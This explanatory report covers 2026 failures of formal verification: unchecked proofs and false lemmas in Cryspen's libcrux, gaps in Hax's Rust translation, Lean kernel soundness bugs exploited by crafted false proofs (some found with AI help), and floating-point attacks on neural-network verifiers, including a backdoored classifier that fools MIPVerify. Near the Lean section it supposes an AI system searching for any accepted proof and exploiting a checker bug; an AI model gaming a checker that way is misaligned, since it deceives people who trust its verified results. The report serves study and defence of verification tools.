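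The third fault shows how far this could go. One libcrux function reads 12-bit numbers, which lie between 0 and 4,095, from a row of bytes. A lemma, or auxiliary theorem, stated that each of these numbers fits in a single bit. An engineer had apparently copied it from the function for 1-bit numbers in March 2025, in a change intended to replace an admitted step with a real proof. F* accepted the false lemma for the following reasons:

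1. The build skipped the proofs of slow modules unless someone changed a setting, and this module was on the list of slow ones.
2. The lemma relied on a custom proof procedure that admitted everything when F* was running in this weaker mode.
3. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or automated check that changed the setting.

Cryspen's status file nevertheless listed the module as proved correct. A comment at the top of the module gave its status as "lax", the name of the weaker mode. According to flyingpenguin, F* actually checked the proofs for 58.4% of the ML-KEM code, and for none of the ARM version.

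F* would presumably have rejected the lemma if anyone had run the check, so this was not a soundness bug. libcrux's build skipped proofs on purpose, and the documentation did not reflect this, whereas the IronFleet build tool had treated a crash as success.

The fourth fault was in ML-DSA. Red Sky Alliance explains that an axiom about multiplication in the Intel version of the code described a number multiplied by itself instead of by a second number. Even if F* checks every step of a proof that uses this axiom, the conclusion may still be false.

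### Was there a bug in verified code?

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) based much of Cryspen's defence on HACL*, an older library he had helped build with colleagues at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F*, and Firefox and Linux both use the result. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect it to particular platforms.

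HACL* has been in use since 2017. According to Bhargavan, its developers have twice found bugs in the specifications since then, and users have more often found bugs in the unproved C, for example in code that handles byte order. The unproved C is little more than 1% of the generated code, so reviewers know where to look first. Bhargavan says large verified components remained free of bugs. This is a good record for widely used software, but it is a developer's own summary, not a systematic search like the one with Csmith.

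Verification had also helped people outside Cryspen. The company says its work on Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM, exposed exploitable flaws in several other implementations. These apparently included KyberSlash, a timing leak that Symbolic Software also found in its own Kyber library.

In his reply, Bhargavan openly listed the tools and compilers that users must trust, described libcrux as young and unfinished, and warned that it offers no proof against timing leaks in the compiled program. He also acknowledged two recent bugs and took the blame for one. Kobeissi answered that Bhargavan had left out four others, including the hpke-rs counter, and that Cryspen had promoted its unfinished libraries for use in products such as Signal.

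Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The three ML-KEM faults do not refute this if "code" means the program that people run, because all three were in specifications or proofs, and Kobeissi did not show that the corresponding Rust code computed anything incorrectly.

However, the reply described the project too generously. Bhargavan counted wrong specifications among HACL*'s bugs, and libcrux had wrong specifications too. He also wrote that every change had to pass verification again before Cryspen merged it, which cannot have been true of modules whose proofs the build skipped. Even the careful description of 2025 named serialization and the high-level algorithms as verified, but the false lemma was in a serialization module, and the build accepted the proof for high-level encryption without checking it.

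Both sides used "verified" loosely. If it means that F* has checked the proof, then the modules that the build admitted without checking their proofs were not verified code. Their faults then do not contradict Bhargavan, but Cryspen had verified less than it advertised. If "verified" means whatever Cryspen listed as verified, then verified code did contain bugs. Kobeissi's phrase "inside the boundary" is ambiguous in the same way, because the three ML-KEM faults were in code that Cryspen advertised as verified but that its checked proofs did not cover. VIPER's promoters had likewise claimed a step in the proof that nobody had completed.

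A later fault might count against Bhargavan more directly. RustSec's May advisory, *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026), describes running code that could accept an invalid signature if an attacker had also crafted the public key. It does not mention whether the function had a proof.

### The translation from Rust

Even when F* does check a proof, the proof is about the F* translation of the program, which Hax produces in 35 steps. Nobody has proved that these steps preserve the program's meaning. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, gives five short programs that pass ordinary tests and translate without warnings, but have security gaps that the proofs miss. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* defines a facade as verification that was performed but covers less than it seems to, and distinguishes it from verification theatre, in which people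 claim verification they have not performed.

One program is supposed to clear a certain bit of a secret signing key, but it sets the bit and then uses a Hax command to assume that the bit is clear. This creates a contradiction in the translation. F* can prove anything from a contradiction, so it accepts every later claim about the function. The example is a little contrived, since the command is meant for adding assumptions and a reviewer can find it with a text search. Signal's ratchet code uses the command to assume that some data has the expected length. Still, one careless assumption is enough to make a proof worthless. Kobeissi sensibly suggests that Hax should check for contradictions.

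Another program concerns the loop in ML-DSA that discards candidate signatures if they would reveal information about the secret key. Without this loop, an attacker could recover the key from about 1,000 signatures. To prove that a loop ends, F* needs a quantity that decreases in every round. If the programmer does not supply one, Hax uses the constant 0. F* would then have to prove that 0 is less than 0, which is impossible, so it cannot prove anything about what the loop does.

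That leaves an important property unproved, but it does not make F* prove something false. When run in full, F* rejected both of Kobeissi's loop examples, though for an unrelated technical reason. They would pass only if a build admitted them (accepted them without proof), which he says projects do in practice.

F* accepted the other three programs in full. One exploits the difference between test and release builds that also mattered in hpke-rs, because Hax treats an overflow as stopping the program. A verified caller would have to prove that its numbers stay in range, so this gap matters mainly where unverified code calls verified code. The last program is a correct version of the ChaCha20 cipher, which rotates groups of bits by fixed amounts. Hax's library does not define rotation, so F* cannot establish what the cipher computes. It could still detect a wrong rotation amount if the specification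 used the same undefined operation.

Kobeissi wrote all five programs himself, so they are examples of what Hax can miss rather than faults in libcrux. He agrees that Hax works as claimed for functions with bounded loops and precise specifications, and thinks several of the gaps are easy to close. Closing two of the gaps would require translating Rust at a later stage of compilation, as the tool Aeneas does.

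Cryspen, now called pereq, has since released Hax 0.4, which can translate to Lean with the help of Aeneas, and has used it to verify an implementation of the SHA-3 hash function. Kobeissi's criticism may not have prompted the move to Lean, because Bhargavan had already mentioned experiments with Lean in February.

### Amazon's verified cryptography

Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, and found the same types of failure in both. He thought Amazon managed them better. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, Amazon says that it has verified only parts of its library, keeps machine-readable records of what it has proved for which processors, and checks the proofs automatically whenever the code changes.

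Amazon also claims less than Cryspen about much of its code. Kostic (2026) explains that Amazon's proofs for its ML-KEM C code cover memory and type safety, and only in some cases whether the code computes the right result. Amazon does prove that its hand-written assembly computes the right result. Amazon Web Services (2026) counts 384 C proofs and 63 assembly proofs across ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Cryspen tried to prove that much more of its code computes the right results, and such an ambitious claim is harder to keep accurate while the code is changing.

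Amazon's code also had faults, despite clear documentation. AISLE, using its own automated analyser, reported eight issues in AWS-LC and five in s2n-tls, Amazon's library for secure connections.

Two papers published since August describe safeguards against failures like those in libcrux. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents an AI system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a cryptographic library in 11.4 hours, for about $467. People supplied the main specifications, and automatic checks reject a result if the AI has removed something it was supposed to prove. The proofs cover only the portable version of the code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), engineers working on Microsoft's SymCrypt library mark the verified functions in the source code. They also test their models of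 special processor instructions against real processors. A similar test should have exposed the faulty replacement code that Valsorda reported in November 2025.

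## Can the program that checks proofs be trusted?

The false lemma in libcrux survived because nobody ran the check. Anyone who does run a check relies on the program that performs it, and in 2026 researchers found soundness bugs in several such programs. They usually demonstrated a bug with a proof of False, which is an accepted proof of a contradiction. One such proof makes a checker useless, because the checker will then accept a proof of any statement. Suppose it has accepted both A and not-A, and let B be any other statement. "A or B" follows from A, and not-A rules out A, so B follows.

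### Two ways to build a checker

HOL and Isabelle follow Milner's LCF design, in which only the kernel can create a theorem. Paulson's *Computational Logic* (2017) notes that users' own code cannot compromise correctness in this design. The kernel carries out each step without keeping a record of it. This saves memory, but anyone who doubts a theorem can usually check it only by rerunning the whole proof in the same program.

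In the other design, the proof assistant produces and keeps proofs that a small, separate program can check. This requirement is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath project in the 1960s. Cohn called the same idea "proof deliverables", meaning proofs that a supplier hands over for others to check.

Lean works this way. A Lean proof is an expression, and a checker works out which statement the expression proves. For example, this is a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A":

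`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

A checker reads it as follows:

1. `h` stands for any proof of "A and B".
2. `h.2` is the second half of that proof, so it proves B. `h.1` is the first half, so it proves A.
3. The angle brackets combine the two into a proof of "B and A".
4. The whole expression therefore turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A", as the theorem requires.

If someone had swapped `h.1` and `h.2`, the checker would have derived "A and B" instead of the required statement and rejected the proof. Anyone can write a program that follows these rules. Lean's official kernel is written in C++, and Chris Bailey wrote an independent one, nanoda, in Rust.

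Both designs assume that the logic itself contains no contradiction. Logicians know quite precisely how strong this assumption is for Lean. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, into a logic like Lean's and back. The translation back needs extra axioms about very large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) says that the work of Werner and Mario Carneiro shows Lean's logic is consistent exactly when this extended set theory is. It also proves that the two systems prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore imply one in that set theory, and nobody has found one. The Lean faults of 2026 were mistakes in the programs that apply the logic's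 rules.

### Reading the statement

Even if the checker is perfect, a reader can misunderstand what has been proved. In the 1990s Robert Pollack, who studied how people come to believe machine-checked proofs, distinguished checking that a proof establishes a formal statement, which a program can do, from confirming that the statement is the intended one, which a person has to do. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, gives users the same warning.

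Even a short statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, but nobody can prove it because it is false: 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3.

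A mistake that makes a statement false will usually be discovered when the proof fails, as the wrong specification in libcrux should have been. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because the proof can still succeed. Suppose someone corrects the Fermat example by requiring positive numbers, but accidentally also requires c to be smaller than a. The new statement is true and very easy to prove, because a^n alone is larger than c^n. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would not be a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

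Long statements are much harder to review. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand what it proved, a reader must understand about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the list described one of the groups wrongly, it would probably leave out a real group, and the theorem would be false. However, an overly narrow definition of "simple group" could make the theorem easier to prove.

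Sometimes the code doesn't cover a paper's main result. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

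### The bugs of 2026

In January, Hanson (2026) posted a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed two tools for rechecking Lean proofs (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*). The proof gave Lean's kernel a malformed number, which the kernel evaluated as both larger and no larger than another number. Henrik Böving explained in the discussion that Lean's everyday kernel takes shortcuts for speed and is designed for users who mean well. A separate tool, comparator, is meant for hostile proofs. It writes the proof out as text and reads it back before checking it, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof failed. The developer of SafeVerify, one of the two tools that had accepted the proof, fixed SafeVerify within six hours.

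In March Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 and tips from experts to search for proofs of False, and found seven in Rocq and three in Lean's independent checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that month that independent checkers are the defence against such bugs. His argument was reasonable, although the Lean checkers that failed in Stérin's search were the independent ones.

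Two bugs in the official kernel followed in July. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A finished definition must not contain a free variable, which is a name that stands for nothing outside the argument that introduced it. The kernel enforced this rule for theorems and ordinary definitions, but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents it normally hides from later proofs. The developers added the missing check. A hostile program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

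The second bug attracted much more attention because a proof that relied on it seemed to settle a famous problem. The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted.

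De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to how Lean's kernel handles nested types, which users can define for data that contains smaller pieces of the same type. A tree, for instance, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. For each nested type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If the data never used one of the type's parameters, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter and the kernel skipped part of the checking for it, so it could accept a meaningless expression. Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier tested lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July. An hour later, the developers had a fix ready that makes the kernel check these parameters too.

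The disproof had also passed nanoda, which did not have this bug but had an unrelated one. When a proof extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not check the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had already reported this, and a fix was available, but the disproof had passed a version from a week earlier, which accepted the expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

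Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean developers search for more bugs, using an AI model that specialises in cybersecurity. By 1 August they had fixed several. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) shows that at least one of these could fool comparator too, unless the user also ran an external checker. The search soon found three more routes to a proof of False, which Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes:

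- **Equality.** The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it also treated a and c as equal. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so the answer for a and c could depend on which questions it had answered before. A crafted proof exploited this. The kernel now remembers only the answer for each pair.
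- **Statements and data.** Lean counts all proofs of the same statement as equal. A proof that some number exists must therefore not reveal which number it used, because otherwise a proof using 1 and a proof using 2 would give 1 = 2. When the kernel could not tell whether something was a statement, it assumed that it was not, and skipped this safeguard. It now rejects such cases.
- **Memory.** Lean counts how many references there are to each object in memory, so that it can reuse the space when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits and could wrap round, like the sum in the binary search. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to make Lean reuse space that still held part of a proof. An object whose counter overflows now stays in memory permanently.

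In September the security company Trail of Bits published another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. This one exploited a fault in a library function that extracts part of a text, not a bug in the kernel. For a one-byte extract at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has a command that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. The false proof used ordinary evaluation to show that the extract was empty and this command to show that it was not.

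The editor displayed the check marks that normally mean a proof is complete. But Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, and here the list included an extra one for the compiled code. A careful reader could have spotted this extra axiom, much as a text search finds the assumptions in a Hax program. The developers fixed a related memory fault about three hours after the report, and the mismatch itself after five days.

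### What a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the invalid proofs people give it. The chance that both accept the same invalid proof is

P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

If two checkers each make a mistake on one proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about the same proof is one in a million. If the second checker repeats one in ten of the first one's mistakes, the chance is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

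Checkers for the same logic may share some bugs, because the people who write them can misunderstand the same difficult rule or copy each other's solutions. De Moura reports that another Lean checker, lean4lean, had the nested-type bug too, because its author had based that part on the official kernel.

The calculation is even less useful when someone deliberately searches for an invalid proof that both checkers accept. The one-in-1,000 figure is an average over the mistakes people happen to make, and an attacker does not choose proofs at random. Even if each invalid proof had only a one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, someone who tried ten million unrelated ones would have a 99.995% chance of finding at least one that passed. Someone who knows of a bug in each checker may need only one attempt, because they can build a proof that exploits both bugs, as the Collatz disproof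 did.

The bugs of July and August show how well nanoda worked as a second checker in practice:

| Fault in Lean's official kernel or runtime | Outcome with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Nested types | A week-old version accepted the false proof |
| Other kernel faults fixed by 1 August | Caught all of them |
| Equality | Rejected both false proofs |
| Statements and data | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory | Unaffected |

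De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that independent checking still works, since the disproof had needed two separate bugs and an out-of-date copy of nanoda. That was fair at the time, but the fault with statements and data, which came to light later in August, weakens his argument because nanoda apparently made the same mistake as the official kernel. A second checker clearly makes an attack harder, but multiplying the two error rates doesn't give the risk, since both checkers can make the same mistake.

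### How much belongs in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, blamed the July bug on Lean's large kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that a proof assistant should assume a few simple principles and derive everything else from them. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who compared postulating what one wants to theft and deriving it to honest toil.

Lists are a simple example of the toil. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for types of this kind. A system based on set theory can instead define an operation that takes a set X and returns the empty list together with every list made by putting one item in front of a member of X. Applying it to the empty set gives only the empty list. Applying it again gives the lists with at most one item, then those with at most two, and so on. The smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged contains exactly the finite lists.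 Every step uses principles that the set-theory kernel already has, so a programming mistake can make the construction fail but cannot create a contradiction.

Paulson also thinks that keeping whole proofs wastes memory. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that the spare has broken down too. He knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, but de Moura had described one from 2022 in his March post. Nanoda also rejected most of the later false proofs, though the people who built them already knew they were false.

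The best argument for storing proofs is that the kernel can then check them in a separate process. After the Collatz disproof, some people suggested stopping users' programs from sending definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could also write a proof file directly or tamper with the computer's memory. In his view, the kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process. An LCF-style kernel usually runs in the same process as its users' code and relies on the programming language to protect it from that code.

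Paulson's argument is stronger on the number of rules in the kernel and on arithmetic. Lean's official kernel uses an outside library for very large numbers, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) warns that older versions of that library could lead Lean to accept false results. Isabelle can calculate by ordinary inference steps, without such a library.

A richer kernel is more convenient. Lean's kernel can apply the rules for a data type automatically, by computing, so a proof doesn't need to mention each use. Paulson was not sure why logics like Lean's could not derive such rules from simpler ones. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has since shown that they largely can. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types, which include lists and trees, from five basic types and then proves that the usual rules hold. But the rules hold as theorems,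 so a proof that relied on this construction would have to cite them where the kernel now applies them by computing.

Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel and working on smaller alternatives, which concedes part of Paulson's argument. Paulson himself recommends HOL Light or HOL4 over Isabelle for people whose main concern is soundness, and he says Isabelle has had a few more bugs.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

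In 1979 Harvey Abramson asked who would verify the verifier. By 2026 several people were trying to verify proof checkers. Paulson mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, and Carneiro had spent years on a proof that lean4lean is correct. The July bug affected a part of lean4lean that Carneiro's proof did not yet cover, and de Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed it.

Breitner first tried a less ambitious checker, which would justify each of its steps in a small LCF-style system for set theory. Every accepted proof would have come with its own justification, so nobody would have needed to prove the whole checker correct. The checker could handle a good part of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

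The next attempt was con-leche, a Lean checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean's expressions as sets and shows that everything con-leche accepts is true under this interpretation. False is not true under it, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. The verified checker is still fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, using fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

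This does not completely answer Abramson. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let an invalid proof through. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug, since the known ones needed deliberately constructed input. Other checkers can also examine the same proof. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so some assumption of this kind will always remain.

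The proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk from this gap, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. To go unnoticed, a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime would now have to coincide with a similar fault in Rust's. There is better reason to expect independent errors here than with nanoda and the official kernel, because the remaining risk lies in two unrelated sets of tools instead of two people's readings of the same rules. Since October, Lean has included a command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four other checkers, including con-leche and con-ron.

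The size of proofs is still a problem. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena reports that a first attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and that compiling it succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says that the current way of using external checkers does not work at that scale.

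### Has an important theorem fallen?

No published account of these bugs mentions an important accepted theorem that turned out to depend on one. Gopinathan isolated the bug behind Kumar's disproof three days after it appeared. Lean's developers say the three August bugs needed deliberately constructed input and would not arise in ordinary work.

The recheck of mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems, is more direct evidence. If one of their proofs had relied on a kernel bug, con-leche should have rejected it, unless con-leche's own compiler or runtime was also at fault. In November mathematicians also used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

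Ordinary mathematical mistakes have done more damage. OpenAI's October collection has so far lost three papers to a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to. Lean's guide still groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends comparator for both. This precaution is sensible because an AI system searching for any proof that the checker will accept could find a bug even if nobody intended it to.

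## Do proofs about neural networks hold for the deployed network?

A deployed neural network can violate a property that a tool has proved about it, because the proofs usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the programs that run networks calculate with rounded numbers. Most tools that verify neural networks also calculate with rounded numbers, unlike proof assistants such as Lean, which check exact statements.

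### What the tools prove

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into a score for each possible answer. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network's answer is usually the one with the highest score.

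Engineers do not choose the weights by hand. A training program adjusts them until the network does well on a set of examples. There is often no specification to prove, because nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. The usual substitute is a more modest property called local robustness. For a particular input x and a distance ε, it requires that

argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

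Here f(x) is the list of scores, argmax picks the answer with the highest score, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any number in the input. For an image, the property means that changing each pixel by up to ε cannot change the answer. This is worth proving because changes too small for people to notice can make a network give a different answer.

A network with one input and two neurons shows how such a proof works:

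h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

Suppose that the answer is "yes" if y is positive and "no" otherwise. For x = 2, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 2.5, so the answer is "yes". To prove robustness for ε = 0.5, a tool can calculate with whole intervals instead of single numbers:

1. x lies between 1.5 and 2.5.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and h₂ between 0.5 and 1.5.
3. y is at least 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the answer is always "yes".

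For ε = 1, h₁ lies between 1 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The same method shows only that y is at least 2 × 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the answer is "yes" for all these inputs, although it is. The bound is this low because it combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with the value of h₂ at x = 3. Splitting the interval in two gives a proof, since y is at least 0.5 when x is between 1 and 2, and at least 1.5 when x is between 2 and 3. For ε = 2 the property is false, since x can then be 0, where y is −0.5.

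Given enough time, a complete verifier will find either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop without finding either, but it is usually faster and can handle larger networks.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The founding case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they worried was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing it with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues pointed out in *Reluplex* (2017) that simulations could not rule out faulty advice between the simulated points.

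Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible answers: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network's answer is the one with the lowest score.

Each of the 300 neurons can be active, in which case it passes its sum on, or inactive, in which case it outputs zero. Checking every combination could mean solving 2^300 problems, about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids most of this work by starting with values that may break the ReLU rule and then repairing them. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

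They tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the answer is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested |
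| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the answer is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the answer is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. As with VIPER's conditional jumps, people had to decide whether the design or the specification was wrong. The last failure was a real inconsistency with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

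Most of these properties are about flying, unlike local robustness. Engineers could write them down because the five inputs have physical meanings. Katz and colleagues also checked one network for local robustness at five input points. At one of them, the largest safe ε was between 0.025 and 0.05.

### What the tools can handle now

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in 2025 on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools competed in 2026 on 30 sets with 3,618 problems. The problems still include the ACAS Xu properties. Some of these took days to check in 2017,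 but the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Like other leading tools, it combines a refined version of the interval method with splitting and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Vibecheck came second, settling only 56 fewer problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

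The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (weights and constants). Some of the verification problems for it allow changes to a single pixel, and others to the whole image. Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters, and their architecture, the transformer, is harder to verify. The competition's two image transformers have at most 76,000 parameters each. They were made shallow and narrow so that verification tools could handle them, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly.

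Local robustness is the most common property, but there are others. One set of problems is about whether predicted power flows stay within a grid's limits. Another is about whether a network's estimate of an aircraft component's remaining life moves in the right direction as its inputs change.

Proofs are also much easier to obtain for networks trained with verification in mind, but this training can reduce accuracy. One network in the competition, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, correctly classifies 83.5% of test images. α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on 66.0% of them, with ε at 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

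Competitors lose 150 points for a wrong result and gain 10 for a correct one. Even so, the organisers counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples from eight tools. The winner had one, and another tool had 955, which its developer blamed partly on a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. These counts could be too low, because nobody may notice when a tool wrongly reports a proof if no other tool finds a counterexample. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) therefore introduced test problems with hidden counterexamples, and the 2026 competition included 60 problems from a set inspired by that work.

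### How rounding breaks a proof

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions. Suppose that a computer keeps three significant digits, and that a neuron adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

| Order | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 | 1.004, stored as 1.00 | 1.004, stored as 1.00 |
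| 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) | 0.008 | 1.008, stored as 1.01 |

The exact sum is 1.008, so if the network outputs "yes" whenever the sum exceeds 1, we can easily prove that it outputs "yes" here. A processor that adds in the second order also outputs "yes", but one that adds in the first order gets exactly 1.00 and outputs "no". The proof is valid for real numbers but not for that processor.

Real computers typically keep about 7 or 16 significant digits, so their rounding errors are much smaller. However, running a network can take millions of operations, and the order of additions depends on the processor and the software library.

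Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use these errors. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to classify small photographs, and checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They then looked for images that broke its claims:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust.
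2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They made tiny random adjustments to the changed image, staying within ε, until the running network gave a different answer.

They tried this on 32 images for each of the two networks, using five standard ways of running the same calculation on ordinary processors and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. They found such images in 32 of the 64 cases for a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 of the 64 for another GPU method.

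The attack depends on preparing images for which the proof has almost no margin, so rounding is unlikely to cause many failures by accident. But people prove robustness largely to rule out deliberate attacks, so rounding is a serious problem if an attacker can choose the image.

Incomplete verifiers have some protection against accepting false claims, because their bounds are loose. Jia and Rinard tested one, CROWN, which proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. They could still make it accept false claims by designing a network for that purpose.

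### Networks designed to pass

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, considered an attacker who submits a network for certification. They hid a switch in a digit classifier. The switch is a neuron that has to calculate

10^17 − 10^17 + 1

The running network sums 10^17, −10^17 and 1. It adds the 1 last and gets the correct answer, 1. If a program adds the 1 to 10^17 first, rounding removes it and the result is 0. MIPVerify relies on a general-purpose solver that sets its own order of calculation, and the 1 was lost in MIPVerify's result.

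The switch controls a backdoor. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so it reads a 3 as a 4. That pixel is black in every image in the collection, and the proof was supposed to cover changes of up to 0.1, so an attacker could change the answer for every image. MIPVerify reported that small changes could cause a wrong answer for only 4.38% of images, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor.

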